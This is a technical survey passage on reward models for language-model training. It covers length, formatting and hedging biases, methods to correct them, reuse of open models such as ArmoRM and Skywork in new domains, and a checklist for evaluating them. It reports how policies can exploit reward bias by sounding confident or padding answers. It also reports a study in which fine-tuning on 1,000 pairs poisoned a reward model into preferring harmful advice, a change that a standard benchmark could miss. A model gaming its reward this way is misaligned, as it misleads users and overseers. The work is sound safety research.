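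Optimization makes this bias worse. If a policy writes long answers half the time and only length affects the score, best-of-4 sampling returns a long answer 94% of the time. In reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.05$, a reward gap of 0.405 makes a long answer $e^{0.405/0.05}$, or about 3,300, times as likely under the optimal policy as a short one that started out equally likely. Real reward models also respond to content, which limits the effect when answers differ clearly in quality. But adding a few headings or another paragraph is often easier for a policy than getting the answer right. The Starling team warned of such a bias in its own model, and ArmoRM used a verbosity penalty to try to remove this kind of bias.

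### Measuring style with the content held fixed

To measure format bias, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown and then strip out only the markup. The bias for a prompt $x$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$\Delta(x) = r(x, y_{\text{Markdown}}) - r(x, y_{\text{plain}})$$

It may be reasonable for a reward model to score answers with headings and lists slightly higher, because this formatting can make them easier to read. This preference becomes a problem when it outweighs a factual error, which RM-Bench's Hard condition tests.

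The paper's correction needs no retraining. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team found the ten features that responded most consistently to Markdown and set them to zero while the reward model processed an answer. Most such features were in the earliest layers. Across six Llama-based reward models, accuracy in the Hard condition rose by an average of 7.3 points.

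Length is harder to isolate, because longer text usually says more. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems, where a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Even if a reader dislikes the padding, both correct solutions should beat the wrong one equally often.

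All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested showed a statistically significant length bias, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured padded solutions. Several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a shorter wrong answer. One of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 86.5 on RM-Bench's Hard condition, so even a very good score there doesn't rule out a length bias. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the bias toward longer answers from training data have overcorrected it.

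The five models tested were also biased against answers that admit doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. A policy trained on these preferences would learn to sound confident when it is wrong.

Their correction is simpler than a sparse autoencoder. They average the reward model's final states for padded and for concise solutions, take the difference between the averages, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, which they remove from each state $h$ before it reaches the reward head:

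$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the length and hedging biases without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs. It did not work well for flattery, which does not seem to correspond to a single direction.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the training pairs and retrained the reward model, whereas those corrections edit a finished model. They first trained a Gemma 2 9B model on about 74,500 Skywork pairs, then made many small random changes to its parameters. For each altered version, they recorded the loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard conditions.

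If the loss on a training pair tends to rise and fall with the Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The team estimated this relationship for every pair and every condition, then solved for weights that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, which gave fifteen targets instead of three. These are average accuracies over five training runs:

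| Test | Original weights | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench, average | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Accuracy in the Normal condition, where both answers have the same style, fell slightly. Style therefore had less influence on the reward model's scores, but the model was no better at identifying correct answers. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat but barely changed in code.

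The worst side effect involved harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where a reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. On the Easy versions of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The team traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer had beaten a refusal less than half its length. The reweighting had treated these pairs as examples of length bias and cut their average weight to 0.27, reversing the labels of more than a quarter of them. But length and substance go together in these pairs, because a refusal is short precisely when it offers no help. Resetting the weights to 1 raised accuracy to 83.0% without reducing the gain on Hard.

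With fifteen targets, the model avoided the collapse and scored 94.6% on the same questions, but its RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points. The weights were computed from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the main independent check, though not a fully independent one, because the team consulted it when choosing settings.

The calculation took about 2,000 hours on NVIDIA B200 chips, though developers can reuse the weights for related models. With the three-target weights, Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points for a 2B Gemma model and 13.6 for a 27B one. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose by only 2.8, with a standard error of 1.6, so there may have been no real gain.

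A developer might hope to get the same result by simply giving less weight to pairs in which the chosen answer is longer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet tried this once:

| Test | Original weights | Three targets | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6 | 74.0 | 46.3 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.0 | 54.3 | 72.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 64.6 |

The length-only weights turned a bias toward longer, more formatted answers into a bias against them, and RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points. But the correction was extreme, since its formula flips a pair's label once the chosen answer's length advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations above average, although the team left the pairs with the most unusual length differences unchanged. The team didn't tune the correction's strength and acknowledges that a different setting might give a better trade-off.

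## Reusing, adapting or building a reward model for a specific domain

Developers often need a reward model for one kind of work, such as answering patients' questions or recommending products. They can use an open model unchanged, adapt it with their own data, or build a new one. Open models work well for picking answers and labelling preference pairs in familiar domains. In less familiar domains, they can score ten or more points lower than a specialized model, but a specialized model trained on too little data can score even lower than the open one.

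### Why developers reuse open models

Preference data is expensive. The Skywork team needed up to 20 annotators for about nine months, and a developer in medicine or law would have to hire annotators with professional training. An open reward model can be used without further training, and it may cost little to run. Liu and colleagues report that the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 70.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.5 for the first generation's 27B model.

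Open reward models also cover more kinds of requests than most developers could afford to label data for. This breadth matters even for a narrow product, because people will also ask a shopping assistant to do arithmetic or to help with something dangerous.

Researchers also reuse a reward model to make their results comparable. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (October 2026) still trains on a dataset that ArmoRM labelled in 2024, so its method can be compared directly with SimPO, an earlier training method that used the same data, and indirectly with all the other methods in the SimPO paper.

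The best evidence for reuse comes from best-of-N sampling, where RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers can use the benchmark to choose a ready-made reward model for this purpose.

### What projects gained from ArmoRM

*SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting policy. For its training data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote several answers to each prompt, and PairRM, an older reward model, ranked them. In July 2024 the team replaced PairRM with ArmoRM and trained again. The figures are win rates against a reference model, graded by an AI judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 rates are corrected for length.

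| Training method and test | PairRM's labels | ArmoRM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| SimPO, Arena-Hard | 33.8 | 36.5 |
| DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| DPO, Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 35.2 |

The team also changed SimPO's settings, so the new labels may not account for the whole 9-point gain. But all nine training methods the team tried improved on both tests, by 1.0 to 11.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, so better labels are the most likely reason.

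The training had a serious side effect that the AI judges' scores didn't show. The released model solved 57.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, whereas Llama had solved 78.5% before this training. Halving the learning rate brought the mathematics score back up to 77.0% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.6. ArmoRM probably didn't cause the drop in mathematics, because scores had also fallen with PairRM's labels.

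The same method worked better on Google's Gemma-2-9B. With ArmoRM's labels, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 51.1 to 72.4 and its mathematics score stayed level. The model also climbed from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which makes this the only case here with human evidence. ArmoRM's contribution to that climb is unclear because the team didn't train a Gemma model with another reward model's labels. In the blind Arena votes on nine reward models, ArmoRM's labels had made no detectable difference to a Llama policy.

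*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses ArmoRM to help remove personal details from a message before it reaches a cloud service. A language model on the user's own computer takes one private detail at a time and either deletes it or makes it vaguer. ArmoRM scores each rewrite, and the search then favours the kinds of change that have scored well. It stops when a score passes a threshold or the computing budget runs out.

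| What guided the search | Privacy | Word overlap with human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 93.0 | 73.7 |
| A classifier that checks for private information | 94.9 | 30.0 |
| Both combined | 88.6 | 36.4 |

ArmoRM protected privacy nearly as well as the specialized classifier, and its rewrites were much closer to what people had written. The classifier had an advantage because it also measured privacy in the final test. ArmoRM seems to have helped mainly by keeping the text readable. A search that chose changes at random scored 92.2 on privacy, but its sentences were far less natural.

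ArmoRM was much less useful for finding the private details. It did worse than a simple measure of word similarity and far worse than a language model fine-tuned for the job. In a legal test, the system also removed too much. A classifier that predicts the outcome of human rights cases was right 82% of the time on the original texts, but only 48% of the time after the system rewrote every sentence. Nearly all of these results come from automatic measures, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

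ArmoRM's separate ratings are also useful for research on changing preferences. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) uses them to test whether a policy still does well when the mixture of preferences differs from the one in training. Its method beat earlier ones on this test. With these ratings, a researcher can control the mixture exactly, which is impossible with human raters. But the test measures success with ArmoRM's ratings, so the result may not carry over to people.

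### Open models in unfamiliar domains

Three more recent projects tested open reward models on material unlike most of their training data. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, used Chinese prompts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *E-GenRM*, used decisions by shopping assistants on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, used long research reports written by AI agents. These are pairwise accuracies:

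| Model | Chinese, public test prompts | Chinese, real users' prompts | Shopping | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 71.5 | 67.7 | Not tested | 58.8 |
| Best open scoring model tested | 75.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.1 |
| Best general language model as a judge | 73.4 | 72.7 | 80.4 | 91.9 |
| Model built for the domain | 85.7 | 83.2 | 82.6 | None |

#### Chinese prompts

The specialist's advantage is largest in Chinese. CheemsRM beat the best open scoring model by 8 to 10 points and ArmoRM by 14 to 16. It correctly ranked all the answers to a real user's prompt 43% of the time, compared with 31% for the best open model. It is also still good at English, scoring 91.9 on the English RewardBench.

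For its training data, people compared answers to 3,260 prompts and GPT-4o compared answers to about 28,000. GPT-4o's choices sometimes contradicted one another, so the team filtered out the inconsistent ones with a reward model trained on the human comparisons. The team also balanced the data so that the longer answer won about as often as the shorter one.

The comparison favours CheemsRM somewhat, because its human labels followed the same procedure as the test labels. The open models tested also came out before Skywork-Reward-V2, so the gap may be smaller now.

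#### Shopping assistants

In shopping, a general reward model beat two trained for the domain. Sun and colleagues trained two standard Bradley–Terry models on their shopping pairs, starting from general Qwen backbones with 9 and 27 billion parameters. These scored 57.9 and 66.2, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.9 without training on any of those pairs. Apparently, training on a few thousand domain examples was less effective than training on Skywork's 26 million general ones.

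E-GenRM, the generative model that the team built from the same backbones, did better than Skywork. The 9B version led by 1.9 points, or only seven of the test's 373 decisions, and the 27B version led by 5.6 points. These margins may understate E-GenRM's advantage, because a model that compares two answers had to choose correctly in both orders to score a point. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule, compared with 50% for a model that scores each answer separately.

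E-GenRM scores 87.4% in the paper's headline result, 7 points above the strongest rival, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with a written rubric. This version of E-GenRM, unlike Gemini, could look up product information and reviews. Without the lookup, its lead shrinks to 2.1 points.

In a 14-day test on Taobao, training the shopping assistant with the specialized reward model, E-GenRM, raised user satisfaction by 2.3 percentage points. Nobody trained an assistant with the freely available Skywork model for comparison, so it isn't known how much of this gain Skywork would have given.

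#### Research reports

ArmoRM was barely better than guessing on pairs of research reports. Its accuracy was 58.8% on only 160 pairs, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Most of the reports are between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, and the two in each pair are about the same length, so favoring the longer one doesn't help.

No model in this test had been built for research reports. The best results came from general language models prompted as judges, led by GPT-4.1 at 91.9%. But when the judges had to pick the best of three reports, GPT-4.1 fell to 60.1%, below the Skywork model's 66.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 91.3%. AI judges also produced the original labels, using detailed rubrics, and people then removed the cases where they clearly disagreed with the label. Some of the judges' lead may therefore come from similar models agreeing with each other.

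#### Medical answers

*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) ran a medical comparison with 3,000 training pairs and 500 test pairs from iCliniq, an online medical consultation service.

| Model | Accuracy on medical pairs |
|---|---|
| ArmoRM's design, retrained on the 3,000 pairs | 66 |
| Bradley–Terry model, trained on the 3,000 pairs | 68 |
| GPT-4o as a judge, no medical training pairs | 81 |
| GFRIEND, trained on the 3,000 pairs | 83 |

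GFRIEND is a generative model that gets more training data from each human label. It writes several judgements of the same pair of responses, and training favours the correct judgements over the incorrect ones, giving more weight to confident judgements. Two correct judgements and three incorrect ones give six training pairs from a single label.

Its 2-point lead over GPT-4o is within the margin of error, so a general judge did about as well without being trained for the task. The study tested only a retrained version of ArmoRM, so it doesn't show how the released model would do. The scoring models may also have been poorly trained. When the team trained the same designs on 3,000 general pairs, the Bradley–Terry model got fewer than half of the pairs right on two common tests.

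### Take the recipe or the finished model?

Malik and colleagues advise developers to "take the recipe" of a top reward model instead of its finished parameters. The recipe is the training data, the kind of backbone and the training settings, which the developer applies to a backbone closely related to the policy.

This advice is for PPO and similar algorithms, because in the experiments behind it, training with mismatched reward models produced poor policies even when those models scored well on benchmarks. It doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, where the same models picked good answers. Labelling pairs for DPO is probably closer to best-of-N, since both use only the order of the scores.

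The training recipe may need changes for a specific domain. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B did especially well in mathematics, beating even 70B models built on Llama. Malik and colleagues also found that a second pass through the training data can help, although most developers stop after one to avoid overfitting. Eight of the study's eighteen best models were trained for two passes.

The biggest obstacle to reproducing Skywork's recipe is that Skywork hasn't released the preference pairs used to train its best models. Using the finished model may be less of a problem than Malik and colleagues' results imply, since Skywork's Llama-based model also worked well for training a Qwen policy.

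### Options in order of cost

#### Using the model as it is

Reusing an existing reward model unchanged is the cheapest option and needs only enough labels to check that it works. It is most likely to work for general chat, best-of-N and labelling pairs, though the shopping results show that it can work beyond these uses. A developer should also try a general language model as a judge, which did better than the open scoring models on shopping and research reports but usually costs more per answer.

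#### Refitting only the head or the weights

The next least demanding option is to keep the backbone frozen and fit a new head. For example, a clinic with 2,000 answers already rated by doctors could fit the head to those ratings by linear regression, as in ArmoRM.

ArmoRM allows an even smaller change. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the chosen and rejected answers on rating $i$. The developer looks for nineteen weights $g_i$ that minimize the average of

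$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i d_i\Big)$$

over the domain's preference pairs. This is ordinary logistic regression, and a laptop can do it in seconds. With only nineteen numbers to learn, a few hundred pairs may be enough. The weights would no longer change with the prompt, but that is less of a loss when all the prompts are of one kind.

Some evidence suggests a new head can work, but none of it comes from a specialist domain. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes two such models. One was built by training only a linear head on top of Llama 3 8B and is still competitive. The other, URM, adds a new head with separate quality ratings to the first-generation Skywork 8B model. It scored 73.9 on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.1 for the original, a gain too small to mean much. A new head can only use information that the backbone already computes, so it won't teach a model new facts about, say,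 drug interactions.

#### Fine-tuning on domain pairs

Adapting a model with a few hundred examples can bring small gains. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14B model to write out a discussion between several imagined evaluators before giving its verdict. They then adapted it to each of four benchmarks with 200 to 500 examples from related datasets. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on JudgeBench, 2.5 on RM-Bench, 2.0 on RewardBench and 1.1 on human votes. This model writes its judgements, so one that outputs only a score might respond differently.

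Several thousand examples can do much more. The 9B version of E-GenRM went through three stages:

| Stage | Examples | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting, no training | 0 | 55.0 |
| Imitating GPT-5.6 Sol's written evaluations | 4,492 | 68.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct verdicts and facts | 1,503 | 73.2 |
| More of the same, with some especially close calls | 747 | 78.8 |

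The written evaluations improved the model, which reached only 63.3% when the team used the verdicts alone in the first stage of training. The labels were fairly cheap to collect because they came from records of what customers went on to do, including what they bought, but few developers have such records.

The most useful missing experiment would be to fine-tune the Skywork model on these shopping pairs. It already beat the Bradley–Terry models trained on them, so combining general and domain training could well have brought it closer to E-GenRM while using much less compute to run.

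#### Merging models

Merging averages the parameters of several models that share a starting point. It needs almost no computing once the separate models exist, but the evidence for combining domains this way is discouraging. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained separate 400-million-parameter models for chat, reasoning and safety. Averaging their parameters didn't produce a model that worked well in every domain. The unmerged models together scored 86.4 on RewardBench, compared with 75.6 for one model of the same size trained on all three kinds of data.

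This was one attempt with very small models of an unusual type, and Pan gives no scores for the merged version. Larger models may merge better. NVIDIA got a slight gain from a related method, extrapolating between two versions of its 70B reward model, but both versions had the same general purpose. Until someone reports merging specialists successfully, it seems safer to keep them separate and send each prompt to the right one, which requires a program that can tell which domain a prompt belongs to.

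#### Training from a general backbone

Starting from a general language model gives a developer the most control, including over the licence and how well the reward model matches the policy, but it also needs the most data. CheemsRM succeeded with about 370,000 comparisons, most of them made by GPT-4o. The Bradley–Terry models for shopping and medicine had only a few thousand examples, and both did worse than a general model trained on none of them. A developer with so little data would probably do better to start from an existing reward model or train a generative one.

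### How 1,000 pairs can reverse a reward model

Fine-tuning on one domain can change a reward model's preferences in others. Puri and Prakash (2026) showed this in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* by fine-tuning Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. Each pair had one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer, with the harmful one labelled as chosen. They then tested the model on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, careers and home safety. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers in which the more polite one was chosen.

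| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answer scored higher | Average lead of the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.1 |
| Politeness in medical advice | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| Harmful medical advice | 87.6% | −2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | 97.6% | −3.6 |

The two harmful versions still preferred bad advice 86% and 97% of the time in domains they weren't trained on. A model trained on bad medical advice, for example, also preferred bad legal advice. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world, where the two versions preferred the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time.

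On RewardBench 2, the two versions lost about 5 points overall and 7 to 11 points on safety, but both still scored higher than the unmodified Qwen-based Skywork model. Anyone who downloads an altered copy of a well-known reward model could therefore miss the problem, even after testing the copy on a standard benchmark.

Few developers would reverse their labels by accident, so the politeness control is more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning. Its data was harmless, yet the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones fell from 37 points to 3. Part of this drop is only a change of scale, which wouldn't affect a ranking. But the model also began to score harmful advice above sound advice in 9.5% of the pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart.

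The change of scale also matters if the model will be used to train a policy. When score differences shrink to a twelfth of their original size, PPO's KL penalty becomes twelve times as strong relative to the reward, unless the developer adjusts it. Puri and Prakash didn't train policies with their altered models, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

Mixing general preference pairs into the domain data may prevent the damage, although this study didn't test this. It also helps to set aside a few hundred pairs from other domains, especially safety, and test the model on them before and after fine-tuning.

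### A check before reuse

#### Label 500 pairs

The most informative test uses the developer's own prompts and the policy that will write the answers. The developer takes 500 prompts, has the policy write two answers to each, and asks a domain expert to choose the better one without seeing any scores. This would cost $50 to $350 at the Skywork team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, but far more if the expert is a doctor.

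Suppose the reward model agrees with 375 of the 500 choices. Its accuracy is 75%, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{500}} = 0.019$$

or about 2 points. The true accuracy is then probably between 71% and 79%. Halving the error would take 2,000 pairs. For a subgroup of 100 pairs, such as questions about children, the error is more than 4 points, so only large differences between subgroups mean anything.

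Whether 75% is good depends on the task. To find out, a second person should label 100 of the same pairs. If the two agree on only three quarters of them, the reward model is doing about as well as can be expected. If they agree on 95%, the model is making many real mistakes. The model should also clearly beat the rule of always choosing the longer answer.

Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than their separate errors suggest, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose model A alone is right on 50 pairs and model B alone on 30. A leads by 20 pairs, or 4 points, and the standard error of that lead is

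$$\frac{\sqrt{50 + 30 - 20^2/500}}{500} = 0.018$$

The lead is a little over twice its error, so A is probably better. If the two models had been tested on different sets of 500 pairs, the error would have been about 2.7 points, and the same lead could easily have been due to chance.

#### Change the style and keep the content

Published results give a first idea of how much style affects a model. Wang and colleagues list these RM-Bench scores for the Skywork-Reward-V2 series:

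| Model | Easy | Hard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 91.3 | 57.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 54.8 | 35.5 |

The small models are nearly as good as the larger Qwen model when style favours the correct answer (Easy), but not much better than guessing when it favours the wrong one (Hard). A developer who wants to save money with a small model should test it especially carefully on Hard cases.

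To test in the domain, the developer can take 100 answers and make two altered copies of each, one without headings, bold text and lists, and one with padding that adds no information. The change in score means little by itself, so the developer should compare it with the usual score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the 500 pairs. If removing the formatting lowers the score by 2 and the usual gap is 3, formatting could decide many comparisons.

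#### Read the winners

Accuracy on random pairs doesn't show what happens when the reward model chooses from many answers. To check this, the developer should generate as many answers per prompt as the policy will produce in use, say 16, and then read the top-scoring answers to 50 prompts. Mixing each one with a randomly chosen answer and hiding the scores makes the developer less likely to overrate the winners. The developer should look for false confidence, needless refusals, flattery, and answers that all follow the same template.

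If the reward model will be used to train a policy, the developer should also check that it doesn't give nearly the same score to all 16 answers, because that would make training slow. After training, the developer must test the policy on questions with fixed answers, because AI judges can miss a loss of ability. The SimPO team's AI judges preferred a model that had lost a quarter of its ability in school mathematics.

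#### Read three sets of licences

A reward model, its backbone and its training data can all have different terms. All ten open reward models that Christian and colleagues studied are built on Llama or Gemma, so their users have to read Meta's or Google's terms as well as those on the reward model's own page.

The terms attached to training data are the easiest to overlook. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, one of ArmoRM's main sources, and OpenAI restricts using its models' output to build competing products. Starling's pages add a similar condition to an otherwise permissive licence. NVIDIA's human-rated HelpSteer datasets carry less risk. It makes sense to read all of these terms before paying anyone to label 500 pairs.
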